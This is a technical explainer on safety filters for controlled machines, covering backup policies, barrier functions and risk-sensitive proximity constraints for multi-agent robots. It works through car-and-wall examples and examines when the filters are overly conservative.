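# Safety filters that keep actions close to a backup policy: how they work and when they are too cautious

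## What are a safety filter and a backup policy?

A safety filter is software that sits between a controller and the machine it controls. It checks each action the controller proposes, lets harmless actions through, and changes any that could lead the machine to violate a safety requirement. The controller may be a learned policy, a conventional program or a person. Aerospace engineers call this arrangement run time assurance. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, researchers often call the filter a shield.

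Proving that a neural network will never crash a vehicle is very hard, but proving that a simple braking rule will stop the vehicle in time is usually much easier. Safety filters therefore rely on a backup policy, a known rule, such as braking or levelling off, that keeps the system safe if it starts in one of a known set of states. Some filters use the backup policy only at the last moment. Others guarantee safety by keeping every action close to the backup policy's action, which can forbid harmless actions even when the system is far from danger.

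*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a safety filter that has flown on F-16 fighter jets since 2014, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Its single backup manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5 g. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The same design works when the controller is a neural network instead of a human pilot, because the filter does not depend on how the controller chooses the actions it proposes.

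### A car approaching a wall

A car driving straight towards a wall illustrates the basic terms. Its *state* is its distance d from the wall and its speed v. Its *action* is an acceleration between −5 m/s² (full braking) and +5 m/s². The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state.

*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) works through this case with the car starting 8 m from the wall at 6 m/s. The *nominal policy*, whose proposals the filter checks, always chooses zero acceleration, imitating a learned controller that does not react to the wall. Without the filter, the car would hit the wall after about 1.3 seconds. The backup policy brakes at the full 5 m/s² until the car stops, then keeps it stopped.

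The *safe set* contains the states that currently satisfy the safety requirement, which here are all the states in which the car has not driven into the wall. A crash may already be unavoidable from a state in the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but certainly will. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs v²/10 metres to stop, or 3.6 m from a speed of 6 m/s. If it is moving at 6 m/s and is 3 m from the wall, it is still in the safe set, but no action can prevent a crash.

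A useful guarantee therefore has to cover the future as well as the present. Control theorists use *invariance* for this. A set of states is invariant under a policy if a system that starts in the set and follows the policy never leaves it. A filter needs a *certified set*, a set of states from which it can guarantee safety from then on. This set must lie within the safe set, and some available policy must make it invariant. The largest set within the safe set that any policy can make invariant is the *viability kernel*. For the car moving towards the wall, the viability kernel is the set of all states with d ≥ v²/10.

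Few real systems have a viability kernel with a simple formula, and Hess and colleagues note that the computation needed by the standard numerical method for finding it grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Using a backup policy takes less computation. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) starts from a small terminal set in which the backup policy can hold the system forever, such as the states where a car is stopped in front of the wall. It then defines the recoverable set as every state from which the backup policy reaches the terminal set within a fixed time without leaving the safe set. To test whether a state belongs to the recoverable set, a computer simulates the backup policy from that state. A few seconds of simulation can support a guarantee of indefinite safety, because the backup policy can keep the system in the terminal set once it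 gets there.

### The perfect filter

With the viability kernel in hand, one can say exactly what an ideal filter would do. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, call an action safe in a given state if every state that could follow it lies in the viability kernel. Their *perfect filter*, a notion they take from the review by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), *The Safety Filter*, meets two conditions:

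- whatever the controller proposes, the filter applies a safe action;
- if the proposed action is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The definition doesn't specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one. In the coasting car example, a perfect filter can let the car coast for the first 4.4 m and then brake fully, 3.6 m from the wall. Any filter that intervenes earlier blocks actions that are still safe.

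Real filters can be judged by comparing them with the perfect filter. Oh and colleagues also proved that a perfect filter need not reduce the reward a learning system gets in the long run. If a policy is optimal in an environment with a perfect filter, then running it with that filter yields as much reward as the best safe policy. The proof assumes that the perfect filter exists and that every training run begins inside the viability kernel.

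### Barrier functions

The border of a certified set tells a filter when it is almost too late. A *barrier function* h adds a measure of how much room remains. It assigns a number to each state, at least zero on the certified set, and the filter limits how fast that number may fall. For the approaching car a natural choice is

h = d − v²/10,

the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop. At the start it equals 8 − 3.6 = 4.4 m.

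Controllers on computers act in steps, and for them the usual condition reads

h(next state) ≥ α · h(state) + ε,

with α between 0 and 1. In words, the barrier value after the step must be at least a fixed fraction of its present value, plus a constant. When ε is zero, the condition lets h lose at most the fraction 1 − α of its value in one step, and *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) derives the α form from exactly this limit on the decrease. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, explain why the condition keeps the system safe: after k steps h is still at least αᵏ times its starting value, and a positive number multiplied by α again and again never drops below zero.

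A larger α makes the filter much more cautious. Suppose the car coasts at 6 m/s and the filter acts ten times a second, so each step of coasting uses up 0.6 m of spare distance. With α = 0, the filter requires only that h stay at or above zero, and the car may begin another step of coasting as close as 4.2 m from the wall. This is the perfect filter for a controller that acts in steps, because h describes the viability kernel exactly. With α = 0.5, the last step of coasting must begin at least 4.8 m from the wall. That distance rises to 6.6 m with α = 0.8 and to 9.6 m with α = 0.9, which is farther away than the car's starting point. With α = 1, the spare distance may not shrink at all, so while the car moves towards the wall the filter permits only full braking, which is the backup policy.

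The constant ε provides a margin for noise. When noise disturbs the system, the condition usually applies to the average of h over the possible next states, and a positive ε requires that average to exceed zero by some margin. But full braking only keeps the car's spare distance constant, so at the border, where h is zero, no action could satisfy the condition with a positive ε. A designer who wants this margin needs a backup policy that increases the spare distance, or a more cautious h.

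Even then, the guarantee may hold only for a limited time. Cosner and colleagues point out that a system exposed to unbounded noise will eventually leave any bounded set, because some disturbance will be large enough to push it out in a single step. For such systems, the guarantee is that the state stays safe for a given number of steps with at least a given probability.

### Three ways to use a backup policy

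The simplest filter *switches* between policies. It passes every nominal action while the car is inside the certified set and hands control to the backup policy at the border. The 2026 survey *Physical AI* describes the same scheme and adds that a safe switch needs enough lead time to cover delays in sensing and switching. At 6 m/s, the car travels 1.2 m during a 0.2-second delay, a third of its stopping distance. If the nominal policy keeps pushing the car towards the border, control may also jump back and forth between the two policies, which engineers call chattering. Hobbs and colleagues list worn actuators and unhappy passengers among the results.

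A *closest-action filter* avoids the jump. At each step, it applies the action nearest to the nominal action among those that keep the backup policy available, which are typically identified with the barrier condition. The backup policy may never act in such a filter, but it guarantees that at least one admissible action will exist at each later step.

A *proximity filter* only allows actions close to the backup policy's action. Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025) use one in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* for groups of robots, where each robot has to choose its action without knowing what the others are about to do. Their proximity constraint limits the distance between the applied action and the backup action, and the limit depends on how much safety margin the backup policy leaves. At least one action is always allowed, because the backup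 action is at distance zero from itself.

Closest-action and proximity filters are easy to confuse because the proximity filter of Lederer and colleagues also picks the permitted action nearest to the nominal one. But a closest-action filter permits actions based on where they lead, and measures distance only from the nominal action. A proximity filter permits only actions that sufficiently resemble the backup action, so it can reject actions that lead somewhere safe.

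The car example shows how much the filters' results can differ. The car is 5.6 m from the wall and moving at 6 m/s, with 2 m to spare, and the nominal policy proposes to coast. The example assumes α = 0.8 for the closest-action filter, a limit of 1 m/s² for the proximity filter, and ten steps a second.

| Filter | Admissible accelerations (m/s²) | Acceleration applied (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Switching, on the viability kernel | −5 to 5 | 0 |
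| Closest-action | −5 to about −1.6 | about −1.6 |
| Proximity | −5 to −4 | −4 |

All three filters are tested with the same car, backup policy and information, and a perfect filter would let the car coast. The closest-action row depends on the choice of α, and the proximity row depends on the choice of limit, so the table shows what the rules can do but does not rank them.

### Two kinds of conservatism

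A filter is conservative to the extent that it forbids safe actions, and permissive to the extent that it allows them. It can be conservative in two ways.

The certified set may be too small because the backup policy brakes too gently or the filter's look-ahead is too short. If the car's backup policy braked at only 2.5 m/s², stopping from 6 m/s would take 7.2 m, so the filter could not certify a car 5 m from the wall, even though harder braking would stop it in time. In another version of their example, Hess and colleagues use a filter that checks whether the car can stop within the next 1.5 seconds. With brakes of 5 m/s², this filter can certify only speeds up to 7.5 m/s. A car at 10 m/s with 100 m of free road ahead is outside the certified set because it needs 2 seconds to stop, even though it has plenty of room.

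Alternatively, the filter may allow too few actions inside the certified set. Even if the set is as large as possible, the filter may still reject most of the actions the controller could safely take there.

Engineers tend to concentrate on the size of the set. Gruber and Althoff write in *Scalable Robust Safety Filter with Unknown Disturbance Set* that this size mainly determines how conservative a filter is, and Hess and colleagues say that the nominal controller's freedom depends strongly on it. This is right for a switching filter, which permits everything inside the set, so only a larger set could make it more permissive.

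But the rule of thumb omits that two filters with the same certified set can differ in how much they restrict the car, as Hess and colleagues' own comparison shows. They put a switching filter and a barrier filter on the viability kernel and start the car from the same state. The switching filter brakes at the border of the set, 3.6 m from the wall. The barrier filter lets h fall each second by at most twice its current value, and by that formula it starts braking at 6.6 m. Over the 3 m in between, coasting is safe, but the barrier filter forbids it. Braking early makes the stop gentler and avoids a sudden jump to full braking, which a designer may well want. It still rules out safe actions, however, and enlarging the set would not change that. The problem is sharper with proximity filters, because their limit can exclude safe actions well inside the certified set.

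### How to measure conservatism

Four measures are useful for comparing filters, and they do not always agree.

Kim and colleagues define the *filter-inactive set* as the states in which the filter leaves the nominal action unchanged, so a larger set means the filter interferes in fewer states. The set depends on the nominal policy as well as the filter. If the car's nominal policy already braked early, almost any filter would look permissive.

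The *share of safe actions refused* compares a filter with the perfect filter by measuring the fraction of safe actions it rules out in a given state. In the table above, every acceleration from −5 to 5 m/s² is safe for the next tenth of a second. The switching filter refuses none of this range, the closest-action filter about two thirds, and the proximity filter nine tenths. This measure does not depend on the nominal policy and directly shows how much the filter restricts the choice of actions, but computing it requires the viability kernel or a good approximation of it.

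The *frequency of intervention* is much easier to obtain. Hobbs and colleagues suggest counting the seconds or time steps during which the backup manoeuvre is in control, while Kim and colleagues report the percentage of time the nominal controller is in control. This kind of measure treats a slight correction and an emergency stop alike, so it helps to know the size of the changes too. It also gives little information about timing, which mattered most for Auto GCAS, whose designers ranked non-interference above preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could still succeed.

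Finally, *task completion* is whether the system reaches its goal. A filter that intervenes constantly may only slow a robot down, while a filter that rarely intervenes can keep the robot from its goal if it always stops the robot at the one doorway it has to pass through.

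## How does staying close to the backup policy guarantee safety?

The proof relies on the backup policy being safer than it needs to be, so that an action slightly different from the backup action is still safe enough. A bound on how strongly actions affect safety determines how large the difference may be. Lederer and colleagues apply this argument to a group of M agents, such as robots carrying an object together. Each agent knows the whole group's current state, but not what the others are about to do.

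An agent in a group can't predict the next state and reject actions that lead to danger, as a single controller can, because the next state also depends on other agents' actions, which it doesn't know. It does know every agent's backup action, since those depend only on the shared state. If each agent stays within a fixed distance of its own backup action, the group's joint action stays near the joint backup action without the agents having to exchange plans.

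The guarantee is probabilistic and covers a finite number of steps because the noise is unbounded. A policy is *K-step δ-safe* from a starting state if the system stays in the safe set for K steps with probability at least 1 − δ.

### A barrier function from expected future cost

The car's barrier function was a simple formula for its spare stopping distance. Robots with complicated or partly unknown dynamics rarely have such a formula. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer and colleagues, 2022) builds a substitute from costs, and the later filters use the same construction.

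A cost function c assigns every state a number that is at least zero, and assigns every unsafe state at least some positive number ĉ. V(x) is the expected sum of costs when the system starts in state x and follows the backup policy:

V(x) = E[c(x₀) + γ·c(x₁) + γ²·c(x₂) + …], with x₀ = x.

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight and keeps the sum finite. The expectation E averages over the noise and the uncertainty about the dynamics.

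In an unsafe state the first term alone is at least ĉ, so V is at least ĉ as well. If a designer picks a threshold ξ below ĉ, every state with V(x) ≤ ξ must be safe. The barrier function is then

h(x) = ξ − V(x),

which is at least zero on exactly those states. A higher threshold is often possible. The designer can search for the lowest value of V among the unsafe states and place ξ just below it, which enlarges the set.

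Lederer and colleagues use a smoothed version of the simplest cost, which is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. Without smoothing, V for the noise-free car would be zero wherever full braking stops the car in time, so h would stay constant up to the border of the viability kernel and then drop suddenly. A learning algorithm would have no slope to follow, and the proximity constraint needs an h that changes gradually.

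The designer doesn't have to invent the backup policy either. Reinforcement learning can search for the policy with the lowest expected V. Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved when this search yields a usable backup policy. The main requirement is that some policy does better than keeping the cost at its current level forever, which would give V = c/(1 − γ). In the simplest case, V(x) ≤ θ·c(x) for some θ below 1/(1 − γ). By definition, V today equals today's cost plus γ times the expected V tomorrow, and therefore

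E[V(next state)] = (V(x) − c(x))/γ ≤ ρ·V(x), with ρ = (1 − 1/θ)/γ.

The factor ρ is below 1, so the expected future cost shrinks at every step. The full theorem adds a constant offset to the bound on V, so unsafe states need a cost high enough to outweigh the offset.

Replacing V by ξ − h turns the inequality into

E[h(next state)] ≥ ρ·h(x) + (1 − ρ)·ξ.

This is the barrier condition from the previous section, with α = ρ and ε = (1 − ρ)·ξ. Full braking could not meet the condition with a positive ε, but a backup policy that steadily lowers its expected future cost can.

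The quality of the backup policy also mattered in the experiments by Curi and colleagues. In a simulated aircraft whose pitch angle had to stay below a limit, their filter was the only one of four methods that never exceeded it. Doing nothing would not have kept the aircraft safe, so the filter depended on the backup policy it had learned. In a second simulation, a running robot had to stay below a speed limit. The robot could do this by stopping, and one of the other methods also avoided violations.

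### An average that gives bad outcomes more weight

The ordinary average of h can be high even when an action has a small chance of taking the system out of the certified set. Suppose an action results in h = 5 with 99% probability and h = −5, which is outside the set, with 1% probability. The average is still 4.9.

The 2022 filter dealt with uncertain dynamics by assuming the worst among all plausible models, which requires a search for the worst model. The 2023 filter uses the *exponential risk operator* instead. For an uncertain cost C it is

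R_β[C] = (1/β) · ln E[exp(βC)],

where β is a positive number that sets the aversion to risk. The exponential magnifies high costs before the averaging, and the logarithm returns the result to the original scale. For h, low values are the bad ones, so the signs change: −R_β[−h] is a pessimistic average of h. In the example it is 4.83 for β = 0.1, about −0.40 for β = 1 and −4.54 for β = 10. As β approaches zero it approaches the ordinary average, and as β grows without limit it approaches the worst possible outcome.

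The operator lowers the average only where outcomes vary. *Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lederer, Noorani and colleagues) illustrates this with a vehicle driving around an obstacle while its motion is uncertain in only one direction. The filter keeps extra distance in that direction but lets the vehicle come arbitrarily close in the other.

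With the pessimistic average in place of the ordinary one, the safety condition for the group of agents becomes

−R_β[−h(next state)] ≥ α·h(x) + ε,

with α between 0 and 1 and ε positive.

### From one step to K steps

To bound the probability of leaving the certified set in one step, consider the number exp(−β·h). It is above 1 whenever h is negative, and it is positive in every other case. The probability that h turns negative therefore cannot exceed the average of this number:

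P(h(next state) < 0) ≤ E[exp(−β·h(next state))] = exp(β·R_β[−h(next state)]) ≤ exp(−β·(α·h(x) + ε)).

The equality holds by the definition of the risk operator, and the last step uses the safety condition. The 2023 paper had already proved the case α = 0 for a single agent. In that case, the backup policy has to bring V below a stricter threshold than the one that marks the border, and the gap between the two thresholds takes the place of ε.

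For the first of K steps the starting value h(x₀) is known, so the whole exponent counts. About later steps one knows only that h is at least zero as long as the system has stayed in the certified set, which leaves a failure bound of exp(−βε) for each. Multiplying the probabilities of surviving each step gives

δ = 1 − (1 − exp(−β·(α·h(x₀) + ε))) · (1 − exp(−βε))^(K−1).

With β = 2 and ε = 4, the bound for each later step is 0.034%. Over 100 steps from the border of the certified set, the bound grows to 3.3%.

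The guarantee depends almost entirely on the constant ε. If ε is zero, exp(−βε) equals 1, and the formula allows a failure probability of 1 from the second step onwards. Lederer and colleagues used ε = 0 in their own simulations, so the formula gives no guarantee for those runs after the first step.

ε also has an upper limit. Since V is never negative, h never exceeds ξ, so the safety condition can hold throughout the certified set only if ε is at most (1 − α)·ξ. Cosner and colleagues set the same kind of limit for the condition with an ordinary average. One of the simulations of the group filter used ξ = 5, β = 1 and α = 0.1, so ε could be at most 4.5. The lowest possible failure bound was therefore 1.1% per step, or about two thirds over 100 steps.

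The pessimistic average does make the bound much stronger than an ordinary average would. If h never exceeds H and ε is not negative, Cosner and colleagues' result bounds the probability of failure within K steps by

1 − (h(x₀)/H) · (α + ε/H)^K.

With H = 10, α = 0.3, ε = 4 and a start at the highest possible h, this bound is 97% over ten steps, while the risk-sensitive formula with β = 2 gives 0.3%. The comparison somewhat favors the risk-sensitive filter, because the condition is harder for a system to meet at β = 2 than on average. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a prescribed probability of staying safe over a finite number of steps and derives conditions on the controller that achieve it.

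It may seem that one could simply raise β, since β multiplies the exponent. But a higher β also lowers the pessimistic average. Suppose h after the next step roughly follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The pessimistic average is then m − βσ²/2, and the failure bound is

exp(−β·(m − βσ²/2)).

The bound is smallest at β = m/σ². When the mean lies two standard deviations above zero, the best bound is 13.5%, while the true probability is 2.3%. Any higher β weakens the bound, and above 2m/σ² the pessimistic average is negative, so the condition fails even with ε = 0. In the journal article on risk-sensitive filters, Lederer and colleagues describe this as a controller "too phobic to act", which control theorists call neurotic breakdown. They suggest having the filter set β and the stricter threshold together to reach a desired failure probability where possible.

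### From a spare margin to a radius

The closest-action filters of 2022 and 2023 needed no proximity constraint because they were for a single agent and so could check where each action led. The group filter must work without that check whenever an agent cannot rule out danger from what the others might do.

Suppose the backup policy meets the safety condition with constants ᾱ and ε̄ that are larger than the required α and ε. If all agents take their backup actions, the pessimistic average of h at the next step is at least ᾱ·h(x) + ε̄. The filter only has to keep it at or above α·h(x) + ε. The difference is the spare margin:

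Δ(x) = (ᾱ − α)·h(x) + ε̄ − ε.

We can use *Lipschitz constants* to find how far the agents can deviate before they use up this margin. A Lipschitz constant is an upper bound on how much a function's output changes per unit of change in its input. Here L_f bounds how far the next state moves per unit of change in one agent's action, and L_h bounds how much h changes per unit of distance between states. For simplicity, L_f is the same for all agents here, although the original constraint lets it differ between them.

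If agent i deviates from its backup action by a distance rᵢ, the next state moves by at most L_f·rᵢ, and h changes by at most L_h·L_f·rᵢ. The effects of all the agents together change h by at most

D = L_h·L_f·(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M).

This holds for every value the noise may take. In each possible outcome h is at most D lower than it would have been under the backup policy, so exp(−β·h) is larger by a factor of at most exp(βD). Taking the logarithm and dividing by β turns that factor into D again. The pessimistic average therefore also falls by at most D:

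−R_β[−h(next state)] ≥ ᾱ·h(x) + ε̄ − D.

If D is no larger than Δ(x), the right-hand side is at least α·h(x) + ε, and the group meets the required safety condition. Lederer and colleagues divide the margin equally, so that each agent may use up Δ(x)/M. This gives the proximity constraint:

‖uᵢ − backup actionᵢ‖ ≤ Δ(x) / (M·L_h·L_f).

The left-hand side is the straight-line distance between the action uᵢ that agent i applies and its backup action. The right-hand side is the radius within which the agent may choose freely.

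In the car example from the previous section, there is one agent and no noise, so M = 1 and the pessimistic average is the next value of h. Full braking keeps the spare distance constant, so ᾱ = 1 and ε̄ = 0. Suppose the requirement is α = 0.8 and ε = 0. With 2 m to spare, the margin is Δ = 0.2 · 2 = 0.4 m. In a step of 0.1 seconds, changing the acceleration by 1 m/s² changes the speed by 0.1 m/s and hardly changes the position, so L_f is about 0.1. The spare distance d − v²/10 is more sensitive to speed when the car is moving faster, and L_h is about 4 if it has to cover speeds up to 19 m/s. The radius is then 0.4/(4 · 0.1) = 1 m/s², the limit assumed in the earlier table. Braking at 4 m/s², the gentlest braking within that limit, uses up only 0.12 m of spare distance, less than a third of the margin.

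An earlier version of the Lipschitz step also appears in the journal article on single-agent filters, which considers disturbances whose maximum size is known but whose distribution is not. The article multiplies that size by Lipschitz constants to bound how much the disturbances can raise V, then tightens the threshold by that amount. The proximity constraint applies the same reasoning to actions. For each agent, the others' departures from the backup policy are like a disturbance whose maximum size is known in advance.

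### Why an admissible action always exists

Inside the certified set, h(x) is at least zero, and the designer has chosen α below ᾱ and ε below ε̄, so the margin Δ(x) is always positive, and so is the radius. The backup action always lies within that radius, so each agent can find an admissible action without communicating with the others. Lederer and colleagues keep the proximity constraint as a fallback because a rule that makes each agent assume the worst about the others may leave it with no admissible action.

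This argument does not hold outside the certified set. If h is negative enough, Δ is negative too, and no action can be at a negative distance from the backup action. Noise can push the system outside the set because the guarantee is only probabilistic. When this happens, the filter of Curi and colleagues applies the backup policy itself until the system is back inside. The theorem about the group of agents covers only states within the certified set, so anyone who builds a filter based on it would need to add a similar recovery rule.

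### What the proof assumes

The designer has to know a probability distribution over the possible dynamics. It may come from uncertainty about a few quantities, such as a robot's mass, or from a statistical model trained on data. If the distribution gives too little weight to the true dynamics, the calculated failure bound will be too low.

The bound over K steps multiplies the probabilities for separate steps, which treats the uncertainty at each step as independent. This is right for noise, but a robot that is heavier than expected is heavier at every step. Its weight also influences which states it reaches, so it may be especially likely to end up in states that are dangerous for a heavy robot. The product is sound if the safety condition holds for each plausible model separately. If the condition holds only for the pessimistic average over all models, failure at later steps can be more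 likely than the formula implies.

The dynamics and h must have finite Lipschitz constants. Lederer and colleagues argue that this is a mild requirement, because h has one whenever the cost, the dynamics and the backup policy are smooth enough, and designers can estimate the constants from the distribution over dynamics. But if an estimate holds only with high probability, the radius is too large for some models, and the proof doesn't account for them. A finite constant can also be too large to be useful. According to the journal article, Lipschitz-based analysis can cause large approximation errors, and in the simulations of the group filter, Lederer and colleagues tuned the whole radius by hand, to 0.05, instead of calculating it.

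If the constants are unknown, the formula still has a safe limiting case. As L_h or L_f grows without bound, the radius shrinks to zero and each agent must apply exactly its backup action. Safety is still guaranteed, but the nominal policy no longer affects what the agents do.

Finally, every agent must stay within its radius, because the proof adds up the deviations of all M agents, and an agent that exceeds its radius may use up margin that the others rely on. An agent that stays closer to its backup action than necessary does no harm, but the others can't use its unused margin because they don't know about it in time. An unequal division of the margin would be just as safe if all agents agreed on it beforehand and the shares added up to no more than Δ(x).

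### The link between guarantee and radius

The constant ε appears in both formulas. It lowers the failure bound exp(−βε), and it reduces the margin that determines the radius. Raising ε by ln 2/β, or about 0.69/β, halves the failure bound for each step after the first. It also shrinks every agent's radius by

ln 2 / (β·M·L_h·L_f).

This amount is the same in every state, whether the system is near the border of the certified set or far inside it.

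For example, suppose there are two agents with β = 2 and L_h·L_f = 1. The backup policy achieves ᾱ = 0.4 and ε̄ = 5, and the required α is 0.3. The 100-step bounds apply when the starting state is on the border, where h = 0.

| Required ε | Failure bound per step | Failure bound over 100 steps | Radius at the border | Radius where h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 0.034% | 3.3% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
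| 4.35 | 0.017% | 1.7% | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| 4.69 | 0.0084% | 0.84% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 5.00 | 0.0045% | 0.45% | 0 | 0.20 |

The last row demands the backup policy's own ε̄, and at the border it leaves only the backup action. The pattern is easier to see with ε written in terms of failure bounds. Let p be the failure bound per step that the designer requires, and p̄ the bound exp(−βε̄) that the backup policy achieves. The radius is then

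[(ᾱ − α)·h(x) + ln(p/p̄)/β] / (M·L_h·L_f).

At the border, the term with h is zero, and how far the agents can depart from the backup policy depends on how much more risk the designer accepts than that policy carries. If the designer accepts eight times the backup policy's failure bound, three halvings use up the whole radius at the border.

The constant α reduces the radius in proportion to h, but it appears only in the first step of the K-step formula. Setting α to zero would therefore give the agents more room inside the certified set and weaken the formal guarantee only for that step. In practice, a larger α may still keep the system farther from the border, which the formula does not reflect.

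With a higher β, each halving of the risk shrinks the radius by less. But a higher β also lowers the pessimistic average, and therefore the ε̄ that the same backup policy can achieve, so the margin is smaller from the start. Adding agents also shrinks the radius. With the same margin and Lipschitz constants, each robot in a group of four has half the radius it would have in a group of two.

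## Why does the limit bind even far from danger?

The proximity constraint can restrict actions even far from the boundary of the safe set because it measures deviation as a straight-line distance. Lederer and colleagues acknowledge this and call the constraint's use in such situations potentially undesirable. The radius, Δ(x)/(M·L_h·L_f), grows with h, but it also depends on the number of agents, the Lipschitz constants and the upper limit on h. A small example can separate their effects.

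### A case in which the limit costs nothing

An agent moves along a line and must stay between −2 and 2. Its input u lies between −1 and 1, and its position x changes by a tenth of the input in each step:

x⁺ = x + 0.1·u,

where x⁺ is the next position. There is no noise. The barrier function is the distance to the nearer end, h = 2 − |x|, and the backup policy u = −x/2 steers the agent back towards the centre. Under this policy the next position is 0.95·x, so

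h(x⁺) = 2 − 0.95·|x| = 0.95·h(x) + 0.1.

The backup policy therefore achieves ᾱ = 0.95 and ε̄ = 0.1. Suppose the designer requires only α = 0.5 and ε = 0, which leaves a margin of 0.45·h + 0.1. One unit of input moves the agent by 0.1, and one unit of movement changes h by at most 1, so L_f = 0.1 and L_h = 1. The radius is

(0.45·h + 0.1)/0.1 = 4.5·h + 1.

At the centre the radius is 10, ten times the largest input. At x = 2 the radius is 1 and the backup action is −1, so the agent may choose any input from −1 to 0. The barrier condition allows the same inputs there and everywhere else. For positive x, both rules allow inputs up to 10 − 5x, so the agent keeps its full range until x = 1.8, two steps from the end.

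The proximity constraint does not reduce performance here because there is only one agent, the constants are exact, and every input moves the agent directly towards or away from danger.

### Sharing the margin among agents

Now suppose four such agents share the barrier function h = 2 − max|xᵢ|, which depends on the agent closest to an end. The backup policy achieves the same ᾱ and ε̄ as before, but each agent's radius is only a quarter as large.

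If one agent starts at x = 2, then h = 0 and every agent's radius is 0.25. An agent at the centre can only use inputs between −0.25 and 0.25, even though it would need 20 steps at full input to reach either end. An agent at x = 1 has a backup action of −0.5, so it must choose an input between −0.75 and −0.25. It can't stand still or return to the centre at full speed, though both are safe.

The constraint also keeps the agents out of part of the safe range. When the outermost agent is at a positive x, the constraint allows it an outward input of at most −x/2 + (10 − 4.5x)/4. This limit falls to zero at about x = 1.54, so an agent that starts closer to the centre can never pass that point. With M agents, the farthest reachable position is 20/(M + 9), so eleven agents could use only the inner half of the range.

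The proof divides by M because it adds up the agents' deviations as if each could lower h by its full amount at the same time. This barrier function depends only on the outermost agent, so if all four deviate by r, h falls by at most 0.1·r, not 0.4·r. Each agent could therefore safely have the whole radius of 4.5·h + 1, and the agent at the centre could then use every input.

The sum is also too pessimistic for many other barrier functions. In the model used by Lederer and colleagues, an agent's action changes only that agent's own next state, so different agents' changes are at right angles in the joint state. The length of the combined change is then the square root of the sum of the squared individual lengths. If L_h refers to straight-line distance between joint states, dividing the margin by √M instead of M is enough, which doubles the radius for four agents.

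A designer can sometimes avoid splitting a constraint between agents by giving each agent a barrier function that depends only on its own state, such as hᵢ = 2 − |xᵢ|. *Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (2026) does this for obstacles. Barriers between two robots still have to be split, and the method weights them unequally so that the robot further down the chain does more to avoid a collision. This makes the chain easier for the human operator to manoeuvre.

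Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, measured how much of a disadvantage equal shares can be. Their filter divides each collision constraint between the robots it involves. They proved that any non-negative shares that add up to one preserve the safety condition, even if the filter recomputes them at every step. They then simulated groups of 6 to 12 vehicles crossing a small square, and compared equal shares with shares chosen to maximize the smallest margin among the vehicles.

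With equal shares, in about half of the control steps at least one vehicle had no action that met its share. With optimised shares, this happened in about 6% of steps, roughly the rate at which a filter controlling all the vehicles jointly found no solution. In groups of vehicles with different capabilities, the number of runs with a safety violation fell from 118 to 24 out of 160. A proximity filter always leaves the backup action available, so equal shares would restrict the agents' actions rather than leave the filter without a solution. The waste is similar, though, because some agents have more margin than they need while others have too little.

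Sah and Keshavan compute the shares centrally and broadcast them. The agents in the group filter exchange only their states, but each could compute the same shares from those states. They could not give more margin to the agent whose nominal action needs it most unless they also knew each other's nominal policies.

### Constants for the worst case anywhere

A Lipschitz constant must be at least as large as the function's steepest slope, even if the system is nowhere near the point where that slope occurs. For the car moving at 6 m/s with 2 m to spare, the radius of 1 m/s² came from L_h = 4, which is valid for speeds up to 19 m/s. But in the next tenth of a second the car can only reach speeds between 5.5 and 6.5 m/s, where L_h = 1.64 is enough.

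The product L_h·L_f is also larger than necessary because it is calculated as if every change of state pointed in the direction in which h falls fastest. Within one step, a change in acceleration affects the car's speed far more than its position. A direct calculation shows that changing the braking by 1 m/s² changes the next value of h by at most 0.125 m.

| Bound on the change in h per 1 m/s² | Radius (m/s²) | Gentlest braking allowed (m/s²) |
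|---|---|---|
| 0.40 m (L_h for all speeds up to 19 m/s) | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.164 m (L_h for speeds reachable in one step) | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.125 m (calculated directly) | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| No bound (barrier condition checked exactly) | – | 1.6 |

Most of the difference between the proximity filter and the closest-action filter in that example therefore came from the constant.

Good constants are harder to find when h is learned. Lederer and colleagues use a neural network with three hidden layers to represent the expected future cost V. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) explain in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large networks. The simplest upper bound is the product of the layers' largest amplifications, which is highly conservative because one input rarely produces the worst case in every layer.

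Tighter estimates exist, but *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) points out that some lack a formal certificate. One such method extrapolates from slopes observed at sampled inputs. A designer who uses it gets a larger radius but loses the safety proof.

Xu and Sivaranjani's method gives certified bounds on a network's slope over a limited region of inputs, and these bounds approach the true slope as the region shrinks. For a proximity filter, the relevant region would be the states the system can reach in one step. The designer would have to either compute the bounds in advance for many such regions or compute them within each control step.

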